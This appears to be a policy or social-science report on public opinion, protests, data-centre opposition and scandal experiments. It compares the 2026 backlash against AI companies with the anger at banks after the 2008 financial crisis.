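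In February 2026, 59 percent of adults told Pew Research Center they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). Even more, 67 percent, had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. This weakens the case that anger at the companies will produce regulation, since many of the people who distrust the companies also doubt the government's ability to regulate them. NBC's respondents did not trust either party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026).

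Polls about the executives are less informative. In November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. A respondent who admires one chief executive and despises another has no good answer to that question, and a prosecutor or a board could not learn from the totals which executive the public wants punished.

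Data centres are the most concrete target, because people can say what they want done and to whom. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building new ones in the United States, and even more opposed building them in their own communities, according to the October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, quoted in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

### Party, age and income

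In June 2026, Gallup asked the same respondents about AI companies and banks, which allows a direct comparison of attitudes to the two industries. The poll measured feelings about banks long after the crisis, so it cannot show who was angriest in 2009. Each group also contains only a few hundred people, so small differences are unreliable.

| Group | Very little confidence in banks (%) | Very little confidence in large technology companies (%) |
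|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 30 | 56 |
| Aged 35–54 | 32 | 41 |
| Aged 55 and over | 16 | 27 |
| Republicans | 17 | 23 |
| Independents | 32 | 41 |
| Democrats | 24 | 50 |
| Income under $50,000 | 30 | 37 |
| Income $50,000–100,000 | 21 | 39 |
| Income over $100,000 | 24 | 42 |

Age makes the largest difference for technology companies. Adults under 35 are twice as likely as those over 55 to have very little confidence in them. Pew's surveys on AI show that this age pattern is recent. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42 to 55 percent, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59 to 47 percent. The national average has been flat since 2023 despite these changes. Job prospects are one likely reason for young adults' growing concern, since 73 percent of adults under 30 now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty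 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain 2026) also reports that they are more likely than any other age group to expect AI to be bad for them personally.

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to be mainly concerned about AI, a reversal from a few years ago. Republicans were about 15 points more likely to be mainly concerned in 2021 and 2023, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). The parties were level in 2025, and by June 2026 the figures were 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. Pew found that distrust of companies to develop AI responsibly fell from 60 to 53 percent among Republicans between 2024 and 2026 and rose from 59 to 65 percent among Democrats. The change of president in 2025 probably explains much of this, because the Trump administration has championed the industry.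 Distrust of government regulation shifted in the same way, rising from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats.

In Culpepper and Lee's scandal theory, a revelation has the most effect on an issue where people have not yet divided by party. Supporters of both parties are still concerned about AI itself, but the table shows a 27-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in distrust of technology companies, compared with only seven points for banks. If attitudes to AI developers come to follow attitudes to technology companies generally, the next scandal may persuade mainly people who already disliked the industry.

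Income has a weaker and less consistent effect. Low earners are the most likely to distrust banks, but distrust of technology companies is slightly higher among people earning more than $100,000. Polls on job fears disagree about who is most worried. Da Costa's *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans in which college graduates were the most worried. The pollster quoted in AM 1460 The Answer's *Poll* found more concern among people with less education and lower household incomes. The disagreement may come from the questions, since fearing for one's own job is different from expecting AI to destroy jobs in general. Either way, the AI backlash includes many comfortable, educated people who have the time and contacts to organise, which may help explain why it has reached politics while the job losses are still mostly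 forecasts.

### Whether AI is a priority

Disapproval is different from salience, which is how important people consider an issue. A voter may think AI companies are reckless and still choose a candidate because of food prices. To measure salience, pollsters ask people to name the country's most important problem, or to rank several issues, and repeat the question over time.

The polls above cannot confirm the common claim that AI ranks low among voters' priorities but is rising faster than any other issue, because they measure what people think of AI, not whether they care about it more than health care or immigration. Even if AI were rising fastest, that would be weak evidence of political power. If the share of voters naming AI as their top issue rose from 1 to 3 percent in a year while the share naming prices rose from 30 to 36 percent, AI would have grown faster, but prices would have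 gained three times as many voters.

Indirect evidence suggests that the salience of AI has risen. General concern about AI has barely moved in Pew's surveys since 2023, yet in those three years AI went from a specialist subject to one that candidates campaign on. People changing sides cannot explain much of that. More likely, people who were already concerned now care more, or activists and politicians have become better at using existing concern. Legislators have reason to fear voters if the first explanation is right, but if activists are only campaigning more effectively, a well-funded industry can try to out-campaign them.

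The bank polls suggest that public attention does more than disapproval to bring about reform. American confidence in banks was as low in 2012 as in 2009, but Congress passed the main reform law in 2010 and did not pass another on that scale while confidence stayed low. During the crisis, job losses and foreclosures made banking matter to people who had no interest in finance. AI has not yet caused visible hardship on that scale, so its critics have to win attention in other ways.

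### Intensity, action and use

Most polls count a mild opinion and a furious one equally, but the October Ipsos poll let people choose extreme answers. Roser reports that 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent "extremely good". If only people with strong views act, critics who are likely to act outnumber enthusiasts by more than eight to one. Those critics are still only a sixth of the population, which is a better estimate of the potential movement than the 57 percent who called AI bad.

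A person can tell a pollster that AI threatens humanity without attending a meeting or giving up a product. In September 2026, 38 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. If everyone in the first group acted as people usually do when they believe their lives are in danger, the protests would be far larger than they are. Many people in that group probably mean that the danger is serious if it is real, or that they would like someone else to deal with it.

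Use of AI has grown while opinion of it has worsened, according to a Pew poll reported in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* (Landymore, 2026). In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, half of college graduates used AI tools regularly. People can use AI and still object to it, so growing use does not prove that they don't mean what they tell pollsters, though executives could take it that way. A student may find a chatbot useful and still wish that nobody had one, because refusing to use it alone would only put that student behind classmates. Others use AI because an employer requires it. Users' complaints can also come from experience. Adults under 30 are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as to say that they help it.

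Bank customers were in a similar position after 2008. Americans needed somewhere to put their wages whatever they thought of Wall Street, and there was no contradiction in having a checking account and wanting bankers prosecuted. The practical difficulty for critics of AI is that disapproval does little to reduce the companies' income while people keep using the products, so critics have to put pressure on executives through politics, the courts or local opposition.

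## Protest records: from bank branches and Occupy to AI company offices

Going to a protest takes more effort than answering a pollster, so protest records give a better idea than polls do of how many people will act on their anger. But crowd counts are rough. Organisers tend to give higher figures than police or reporters, and some counts include everyone who came during the day, while others include only the crowd at its largest.

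### Attacks and marches against bankers in 2009

The protests aimed most directly at bankers came in the spring of 2009, about six months after Lehman Brothers failed. In Britain the best-known target was Fred Goodwin, who had run the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) until the government rescued it and had left with a pension of about £700,000 a year. On 25 March, vandals broke windows at Goodwin's house in Edinburgh and damaged a car. A group calling itself "Bank Bosses Are Criminals" emailed newspapers to demand jail for people like him.

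The leaders of the G20 countries met in London the following week. On 28 March a coalition of unions, charities and environmental groups led a march that police put at 35,000 people, with demands about jobs, poverty and climate change. Several thousand people joined a rougher protest outside the Bank of England on 1 April. A few of them smashed the windows of a nearby RBS branch, which had closed for the day, and climbed in. Police surrounded the crowd for hours and made more than a hundred arrests during the summit.

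Coverage of the protest soon shifted to policing. An officer struck and pushed Ian Tomlinson, a newspaper seller who was trying to get home from work, and Tomlinson died minutes later. Official inquiries examined his death and police tactics, while the complaints against the banks got much less attention. Schattschneider had warned campaigners that another conflict could draw away their audience.

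Goodwin agreed in June 2009 to give up about half of his pension. Ministers had been demanding this since February, before vandals attacked his house, so the attack probably had little influence on his decision.

Activists in Connecticut hired a bus on 21 March to visit the homes of AIG executives during the row over its bonuses. Only about 40 people went, and reporters outnumbered them. The trip still made national news because most Americans had already heard about the bonuses.

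### The Tea Party rallies

The largest American demonstrations of that year targeted government policy instead. On 19 February 2009 Rick Santelli, a commentator on the business channel CNBC, attacked a government plan to help homeowners who were behind on their mortgages, and called for a new "tea party", after the colonial protest against British taxes. Conservative activists held rallies in several dozen cities eight days later, and hundreds more on 15 April, the deadline for filing tax returns. Nate Silver added up local estimates and got a total of at least 300,000 people. The city's fire department estimated that 60,000 to 75,000 people joined a march in Washington that September, while some organisers claimed a million or more.

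Tea Party supporters hated the bank bailout, but they also opposed help for borrowers, higher government spending and, by the summer, Obama's health care plan. They wanted the government to stop rescuing banks, but few asked it to prosecute bankers or regulate them more strictly. Economists later found that the April rallies changed votes in the 2010 elections, so the anger mostly affected politicians.

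### Occupy Wall Street

Occupy Wall Street targeted the financial industry. *Adbusters*, a Canadian anti-consumerist magazine, proposed it in July 2011, and about a thousand people gathered in lower Manhattan on 17 September. Some of them set up a camp in Zuccotti Park, near Wall Street. They made decisions at open assemblies and never agreed on a list of demands. Their slogan, "We are the 99 percent", set most of the population against the richest 1 percent.

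The camp got little coverage in its first week. It grew after a police officer pepper-sprayed several women on 24 September and a video spread. On 1 October police arrested more than 700 people on the Brooklyn Bridge. Four days later, unions joined a march that drew at least ten thousand people, and by mid-October there were Occupy protests in hundreds of cities. Police cleared Zuccotti Park in the early hours of 15 November and arrested about 200 people.

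Many participants were well off. For *Changing the Subject* (2013), Ruth Milkman, Stephanie Luce and Penny Lewis surveyed more than 700 people at a march that Occupy supported in May 2012. About three-quarters had a college degree, and more than a third had household incomes of at least $100,000. Many of the younger respondents had student debt or had recently lost a job.

Congress passed the main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, fourteen months before the Occupy camp began, so Occupy cannot have caused it. Occupy's best-documented effect was on the press. The journalist Ben Smith searched a news database in November 2011 and found that mentions of "income inequality" had risen from about 91 in the week before the occupation to almost 500 a week. He searched at the height of the story, when any related phrase would have been common. Gaby and Caren (2016), in *The Rise of Inequality*, looked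 at a longer period and found that newspapers continued to write more about inequality after they had largely stopped covering Occupy.

Journalists had other reasons besides Occupy to write about inequality that autumn. In late October the Congressional Budget Office reported that the after-tax income of the richest 1 percent had nearly quadrupled between 1979 and 2007, and a presidential campaign was starting. Even if Occupy caused most of the increase in coverage, journalists could write about the top 1 percent without mentioning banks or asking who was responsible for the crisis. Occupy made inequality a more prominent subject, but that did not in itself hold bankers accountable.

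Bank customers won a more definite concession at the same time. In late September 2011, Bank of America announced a $5 monthly fee for using a debit card. Molly Katchpole, a 22-year-old in Washington, started a petition against it that gathered more than 300,000 signatures, and a separate campaign urged people to move their money to member-owned credit unions by 5 November. The bank dropped the fee on 1 November, saying it had listened to customers. Rival banks had just abandoned similar fees, so Bank of America also risked being the only one to charge. The demand was narrow, and customers could move their money elsewhere. They saved $60 a year, but nobody was punished for the crisis as a result of the campaign.

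### Marches on AI company offices

Protests at the offices of AI companies have been much smaller than the Tea Party or Occupy.

| Date | Place | Main organisers | Main demand | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic, San Francisco; Google DeepMind, London | Individual hunger strikers | Halt development | 3 |
| 28 February 2026 | OpenAI, Meta and Google offices, London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug | Chief executives to support a pause | 300 at peak; 500 over the day |
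| 21 March 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | "Dozens", or 189 |
| 11 July 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Conditional pause | "Hundreds" |
| 17 September 2026 | Dreamforce technology conference, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | End the AI race | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | Freeze on AI development | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national total |
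| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others | Ban on self-improving AI | More than 100 |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq, New York | Stop Funding Billionaires | Freeze, and no bailout | No count |

The hunger strikes began on 1 September 2025, when Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters and stopped eating. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he gave a security guard a letter asking Dario Amodei for a meeting. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to negotiate an international halt. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Two weeks later the company had not responded publicly. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind in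 London. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting.

The best-documented march was also in London. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives an estimate of 300 people at the peak and Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including those who came to a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026), the other main organiser, claimed "more than 300" and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) remembered marching with "thousands" of others. The volunteer was almost certainly wrong, because the organisers had a strong incentive to exaggerate and still claimed far fewer.

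The counts for San Francisco on 21 March are easier to reconcile. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people outside Anthropic, the first stop, while Stop The AI Race's event page lists 189 people as having attended. Some may have joined along the route, and others may have registered but not attended. The group's next march was bigger, but Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, gives no figure more precise than "hundreds".

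Attendance then fell. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen protesters in September, and about the same number came to OpenAI's office in October. But the marches in February, March and July were on Saturdays, while the September and October protests were on working days, so attendance may have fallen only because people were at work.

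The October walkout covered far more places than any earlier AI protest. The group behind it, Irreplaceable, started in August 2026. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) lists climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions among its founders. If all 50 sites had drawn as many people as OpenAI's office did, the national total would have been about 1,200. Campus walkouts could have been larger, since students did not have to travel. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described plans for a mass walkout from local colleges.

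The November protests took place on the Thursday Anthropic first sold shares to the public. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters, and some blocked the front doors. Pho (2026) describes in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* seeing police handcuff at least four people, including Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI who had fasted outside the company's offices the year before. A police lieutenant told Pho that the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that police in New York arrested at least four more people who tried to block the entrance to the Nasdaq exchange. The share sale went ahead and was the largest on record.

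The same people turn up repeatedly in these reports. Trazzi became a spokesman for Stop the AI Race. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was 71 when she kept Reichstadter company during the hunger strike, helped block Anthropic's doors fourteen months later, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). A core of activists this committed can keep a movement going between large events, but adding up the attendance at each protest would count some people several times.

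### Who takes part and what they want

The movement's most distinctive demand is a conditional pause, in which each chief executive would promise to stop developing more powerful models if every other developer did the same. The condition addresses the usual objection that a company stopping alone would fall behind. It also makes the promise easy to give, since no company has to stop until every competitor has agreed. An actual pause would need inspectors, and PauseAI wants independent auditors to monitor companies and countries under an international treaty.

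Other protesters want a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, because they fear that people would lose control of the process. Speakers at the November protest at Anthropic included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that some in the crowd were also worried about a financial bubble. Some wanted to ban AI altogether, according to Malen's *Photos* (2026).

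Many people come for reasons unrelated to either demand. In London, Transformer met picture-book illustrators who objected to AI companies copying their work, a musician who wanted to license only legitimate uses of AI, and many people concerned about the water that data centres use. A speaker who had won a large lawsuit against Apple talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Few of the protesters had followed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that was then in the news, so the organisers had evidently reached people who did not read AI news.

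Irreplaceable has the broadest coalition. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners for the October walkout, including the union National Nurses United, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen, the young climate activists of the Sunrise Movement, and Stop the AI Race. Signs at OpenAI's office read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

These groups can march together because most of them want AI development to slow down, but an offer from companies or governments would probably divide them. A pause on more powerful models would not help the illustrators, since existing models can already imitate their work, and paying illustrators for that work would not reassure someone who fears extinction. Occupy avoided this problem by making no demands, but the AI groups have made several, so companies and governments could satisfy one part of the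 coalition and leave the rest weaker.

The New York protesters made demands that would have been familiar in 2008. Stop Funding Billionaires objected that early investors could cash out while index funds bought shares for people's pensions. One of those arrested wanted the government to freeze reckless AI development and not to "bail out Big Tech" when the bubble burst. In 2008, opponents of the bank rescue had only a couple of weeks to organise. The House rejected the first bill, but Congress passed a revised one within days. The New York protesters have started before Congress has any such rescue to vote on.

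### A statement and a boycott

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) named the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories, who ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures. The statement threatened Anthropic's reputation for caution, one of its main selling points, but any effect on customers or recruits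 will take longer to appear than an effect on the share price.

The QuitGPT campaign asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began in early 2026 after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a campaign group supporting President Trump. It grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon hours after the administration had banned Anthropic. Organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants, but they counted people who had shared the campaign's messages as well as those who had cancelled. According to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, a more independent source, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.

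Within days, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the agreement and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The company and the Pentagon added wording against surveilling Americans. This resembles the debit card fee, because users could switch to a competitor in minutes. But OpenAI's own employees had also objected, and the company may have worried more about losing them than losing subscribers. OpenAI kept the contract, and Brockman remained in his job.

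### Data centres

Opponents of AI have won most often against data centres. The figure already quoted for 2025, 48 projects worth $156 billion, comes from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition. Other published figures differ because they cover different things.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024–March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $64 billion |
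| Data Center Watch | Late March–June 2025 | Blocked or delayed | $98 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled after local opposition | 25 projects |
| Entrepreneur | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | 20 projects |

The sums for different periods overlap, so they can't be added together. Heatmap Pro, a research service that follows energy projects, has a lower count for 2025 mainly because it leaves out delayed projects, which developers can still build. In Data Center Watch's first report, opponents had blocked only $18 billion of the $64 billion outright. At the same ratio, blocked projects would make up about $44 billion of the 2025 total, although the ratio may have changed.

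Entrepreneur's *Americans Are Furiously Rebelling Against AI* (2026) says in its headline that the rebellion has "cost the industry $156 billion", which misreads the amount developers planned to spend as a loss. A company that cancels a project keeps the money it has not yet spent and may build somewhere else. Its losses are the delay, the wasted preparation and perhaps a worse site.

The increase in cancellations is clearer than their total number. Axios, citing Heatmap Pro, also reported a record number in the first quarter of 2026. If the 20 cancellations in that quarter are comparable with the 25 in all of 2025, the rate more than tripled. Morgan Stanley analysts told investors that public opposition was becoming a "binding constraint" on construction.

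Olson's theory helps explain why a few dozen residents can achieve more than a national majority. Each resident expects serious personal harm, such as noise, higher electricity bills or a less valuable house. They also know whom to lobby, because a developer usually needs permission from a local council whose members need the residents' votes. People who march on OpenAI's headquarters have no comparable decision to influence.

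Companies have responded with promises. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would subsidise electricity rates and limit water use where it built data centres, but The New Republic notes that it set up no independent body to check that it did. Even when a project is cancelled, residents gain control over what happens near their homes, but the executives who planned it face no penalty. The company may not be a frontier AI developer, since specialist firms build many of these sites and rent them out.

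### Violence in April 2026

On 7 April 2026, according to The New Republic, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson's eight-year-old son was in the house, but nobody was hurt. Three days later, someone attacked Altman's house in San Francisco with a Molotov cocktail. Police arrested a 20-year-old man the same day. He had written a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies.

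PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attack on Altman's home, and PauseAI disclosed that the suspect had posted in its online chat group. The vandals in Edinburgh damaged Goodwin's property, whereas the 2026 attacks could have killed people. Some commenters on social media celebrated the 2026 attacks. Neither attack won a concession, and violence gives companies a reason to treat their critics as a security problem.

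### What the protests won

Crowd size does not explain which protests got results. No one has traced any effect on the banks to the London march of 2009, though it was about 70 times as large as the London march of 2026. Bank of America, however, gave in to protesters who mostly signed a petition.

The AI protests are much smaller than public opinion of AI would suggest. In the October 2026 Ipsos poll, 17 percent of Americans called AI "extremely bad" for society, which would be about 45 million adults. If one in a thousand of them had marched, the crowd would have been 45,000. But Occupy also began with only about a thousand people and grew after one video, so the AI protests could still grow quickly if an event brought more people out.

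The two waves also differ in timing. People protested against the banks after the crash and the bailout, so they could ask for punishment, repayment or new rules. Most marchers at AI companies are trying to prevent harm. They can still hope to avoid it altogether, but they have fewer obvious victims to show the public, and any success will be hard to prove.

AI protesters claim some victories. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everyone else paused. Stop The AI Race points out that this was the main demand of the protest outside his offices four months earlier. PauseAI told its supporters "one down, two to go", the two being Amodei and Altman. But Hassabis was answering a journalist's question, and nobody has shown that the hunger strikes influenced his answer. His promise also doesn't commit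 Google DeepMind to anything as long as any competitor refuses to pause.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined the July march, noticed that the company's own research institute had recently written in favour of having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, a position close to the marchers'. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and the heads of other large developers supported the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Protesters had been asking for such statements for a year, but so had people with more influence over the companies, including the 1,134 employees who signed an open letter in July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

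The protesters did not treat the September call as a victory. According to the dates in Barmann (2026), *Tuesday Morning Topline*, they held the Dreamforce rally five days after Amodei's essay and three days after news that OpenAI had postponed its own share sale. Two months later, the largest crowd since July gathered outside Anthropic, even though its chief executive had come closer than most to saying what the protesters wanted to hear. They were asking for a ban that would bind the company whether or not its competitors agreed.

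## Survey experiments: what news of a corporate scandal does to opinion

Polls and protest counts show how many people are angry, but they are poor evidence of what changed people's minds. People who follow the news about a bank scandal may have disliked banks to begin with. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different texts. If those who read about a scandal then want stricter rules than the others, the cause is either the text or chance, and with thousands of readers, chance can explain only a small difference.

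Culpepper, Lee and their co-authors have run a series of these experiments. Lee told Grossmann that they had surveyed nearly 70,000 people over almost a decade. The experiments are meant to test the scandal theory that they themselves proposed, so they had a stake in the results. They registered their predictions for the largest experiments in advance, which kept them from changing them to fit the data. A replication by researchers without that stake would still be stronger evidence.

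### Bank scandals in six countries

In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed people in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States three times during 2020. The first survey, which 27,673 people answered, only recorded their backgrounds and opinions. Of those people, 17,474 took part in the first experiment that spring.

Each participant read one short article based on real press reports. The American scandal was at Wells Fargo, which had opened millions of accounts without customers' approval, and the French one concerned a trader who lost billions of euros at Société Générale, according to *How news coverage affects views of bank regulation after financial scandals* (The Journalist's Resource). The researchers wrote five versions for each country. One only described the scandal, and the other four each added a left-wing politician's response,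 a right-wing politician's response, a victim's story, or an account of how banks had "captured" their regulators, for example by hiring former officials. A comparison group read routine business news about a company such as Office Depot or Carrefour.

Participants then rated their agreement with six statements. One was that bank executives who endanger jobs and the economy by taking excessive risks should go to jail. The others were about bonuses, tax loopholes, officials who go to work for banks they used to regulate, the power to punish banks that take advantage of consumers, and the danger that heavy regulation would reduce lending. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher score meant the person wanted stricter regulation.

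All five scandal articles raised support for regulation, by 0.10 to 0.13 points, and the differences between them could be due to chance. An increase of 0.11 is equivalent to one reader in nine moving up a full point while the rest stay put. The sample sizes imply a margin of error of roughly 0.05 points either way, so the effect is almost certainly real but could be half as large as measured. An article praising the bank's chief executive had no significant effect, so banks could not expect flattering coverage to build support for lighter regulation.

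Readers on both the left and the right changed their opinions, even when the politician calling for action came from the other side. Culpepper told The Journalist's Resource that many of his colleagues would have expected people to respond mainly to their own party.

In the autumn, the researchers repeated the experiment with a different scandal in each country. They used only the article about captured regulators, because that version had worked most consistently. It raised support for regulation by 0.06 points, half as much as the equivalent article had in the spring.

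| Country | Spring scandal | Significant effect | Autumn scandal | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Westpac | Yes | Commonwealth Bank | Yes (0.09) |
| France | Société Générale | Yes | BNP Paribas | Yes (0.10) |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank | Yes | Wirecard | No |
| Switzerland | UBS | No | Raiffeisen | No |
| United Kingdom | Lloyds | Only for the "capture" article | RBS | Yes (0.10) |
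| United States | Wells Fargo | Yes | Goldman Sachs | No |

Culpepper and colleagues plausibly attribute the Swiss result to people there trusting big banks more than people in the other five countries did. They attribute the American failure to the heated election campaign of September 2020 and the German one to peculiarities of the article. They offered these explanations after seeing the results, and chance may be enough to explain the failures. With about 600 people in each group, the margin of error for a single country was around 0.08 points, so an effect of 0.06 would often go undetected. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Britain and the two countries where the autumn article failed after working in the spring, because that gap was statistically significant.

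### Villains, victims and captured regulators

The group's earlier experiments compared ways of reporting on bankers. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee ran an online experiment in the United States in 2016, using coverage of Goldman Sachs. Some articles focused on the bank's deals and the personal attributes of its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, who had become the face of finance during the 2010 Senate hearings. Others focused on conflict-of-interest rules. Compared with a control group, people who read about Blankfein as the face of banking had more negative feelings, wanted more market regulation, and blamed banks more for the financial crisis. Coverage of one man therefore affected opinion of the whole industry, which may help a legislator who wants new rules but doesn't help a prosecutor establish what any particular banker did.

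The Australian experiment had weaker results. Culpepper and Lee, in *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, surveyed 1,200 people in late December 2018, after a public inquiry had spent most of the year exposing misconduct by the country's banks. They tested three articles:

- The victims article reported that Commonwealth Bank advisers had charged fees to clients who had died, and ended with a call to break up the big banks.
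- The punishment article criticised the financial regulator for being too lenient, and ended with a call for large fines and jail time.
- The capture article combined facts from the other two and added that governments of both parties did not want tough regulators.

Culpepper and Lee expected the victims article to have the largest effect and the capture article the smallest, because the capture article's mixed message might leave people unsure whom to blame. All three articles made people angrier. The victims and capture articles raised anger by about one point on a five-point scale, and supporters of every party reacted similarly. But none of the articles significantly changed what the sample as a whole wanted done about banks.

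The capture article did raise support for regulation among people who identified with no party. But they made up only a quarter of the sample, or about 60 people in each group, and Culpepper and Lee wrote that they would be "very cautious" about generalising from the study. Australians had also been reading about bank misconduct for months. About three-quarters of the sample agreed that regulators should take banks to court instead of negotiating settlements, which limited how many more people another article could persuade.

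Lee was most surprised that focusing on victims made so little difference. He told Grossmann that he had had "a very strong hunch", based partly on his experience as an organiser, that stories about individual victims would persuade people better than a plain account of what a company had done. But in the six-country experiment, the victim article raised support for regulation by 0.11 points and the plain article by 0.10. He thinks many campaigners share his hunch and could learn from the result.

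The experiments did not test everything that victims contribute to a campaign. Participants read whatever the researchers gave them, but in ordinary life a victim's story may be the reason an editor runs an article or a reader opens it. Victims can also sue. The result is still mildly encouraging for AI protesters, who have few identifiable victims to show the public, because once people are paying attention, an account of what a company did may persuade them about as well as a victim's story.

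### A scandal at a technology company

The experiment closest to the AI case used the 2018 Facebook scandal, in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained private data on as many as 87 million users. Culpepper and colleagues ran the experiment in March 2023 with 3,986 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. About ten days after a first survey, participants read either a long article about the scandal or one about an ordinary company.

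The researchers measured support for regulation with four statements, again on a five-point scale. One called for more regulation of technology companies in general. The others were about profiting from private information, spreading false or harmful content, and accepting fewer innovations in return for stricter rules. The scandal article raised support in all four countries, from 0.10 points in the United Kingdom to 0.32 in the United States. The researchers had not expected any effect in the United States, because the largest technology companies are American.

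Reading the article also increased support among people who had not been natural supporters of regulation. Among centrists and conservatives who read it, the share strongly in favour rose from 36 percent in the first survey to 50 percent. Among progressives it rose from 53 to 63 percent. These figures compare the same people before and after, so they are slightly weaker evidence than the comparison with the control group, but they show how an effect of a fraction of a point can create a majority.

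The researchers also measured salience directly by asking people how important the regulation of technology companies was to them personally. The article raised their ratings by an average of 0.44 points. After reading it, people in Germany and the United States also said they were more willing to act, such as by signing a petition or joining a march, but the article had no clear effect on willingness to act in France or the United Kingdom.

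Culpepper and colleagues think scandals may activate people who normally ignore politics. Readers who came to see the issue as more important started with little intention of taking part in politics and trusted government less than other readers did. This evidence is only suggestive, because it compares readers of the scandal article with one another. Some people who gave unusually low answers in the first survey would probably have given higher ones in the second whatever they read.

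The article mentioned that Facebook had escaped legal liability for the data breach, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected people's answers. Some readers may have been angrier about the lack of punishment than about the misuse of data. If so, avoiding punishment in court could increase public demand for regulating a company.

A scandal at an AI developer could have a weaker effect than the Facebook scandal in this experiment. The article raised support for regulation by 0.32 points among people who had been less angry at technology companies beforehand, but by only 0.13 among those who were already angry. Many of the angry readers presumably wanted more regulation already. Many young adults and Democrats now distrust technology companies, so a new scandal may change fewer of their minds, though it could still make the issue more important to them.

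People on the left and right responded similarly to the Facebook article, but an AI scandal could divide them more. Culpepper and colleagues expect more division when a scandal involves a politically active chief executive, and several leaders of AI companies are politically active. Democrats might see misconduct at OpenAI as a reason to regulate the industry, while some Republicans might see news of it as an attack on the company's president, Greg Brockman, for being a Trump donor.

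### Testing whether anger is the link

In the scandal theory, news of wrongdoing makes people angry, and their anger makes them want reform. To test this, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an article's effect passes through anger. The Facebook article raised anger by 1.58 points, and each extra point of anger was associated with 0.144 points more support for regulation. Multiplying the two gives an effect through anger of about 0.23 points. Culpepper and colleagues conclude that anger accounted for more than 99 percent of the article's effect on support for regulation, on salience and on willingness to act.

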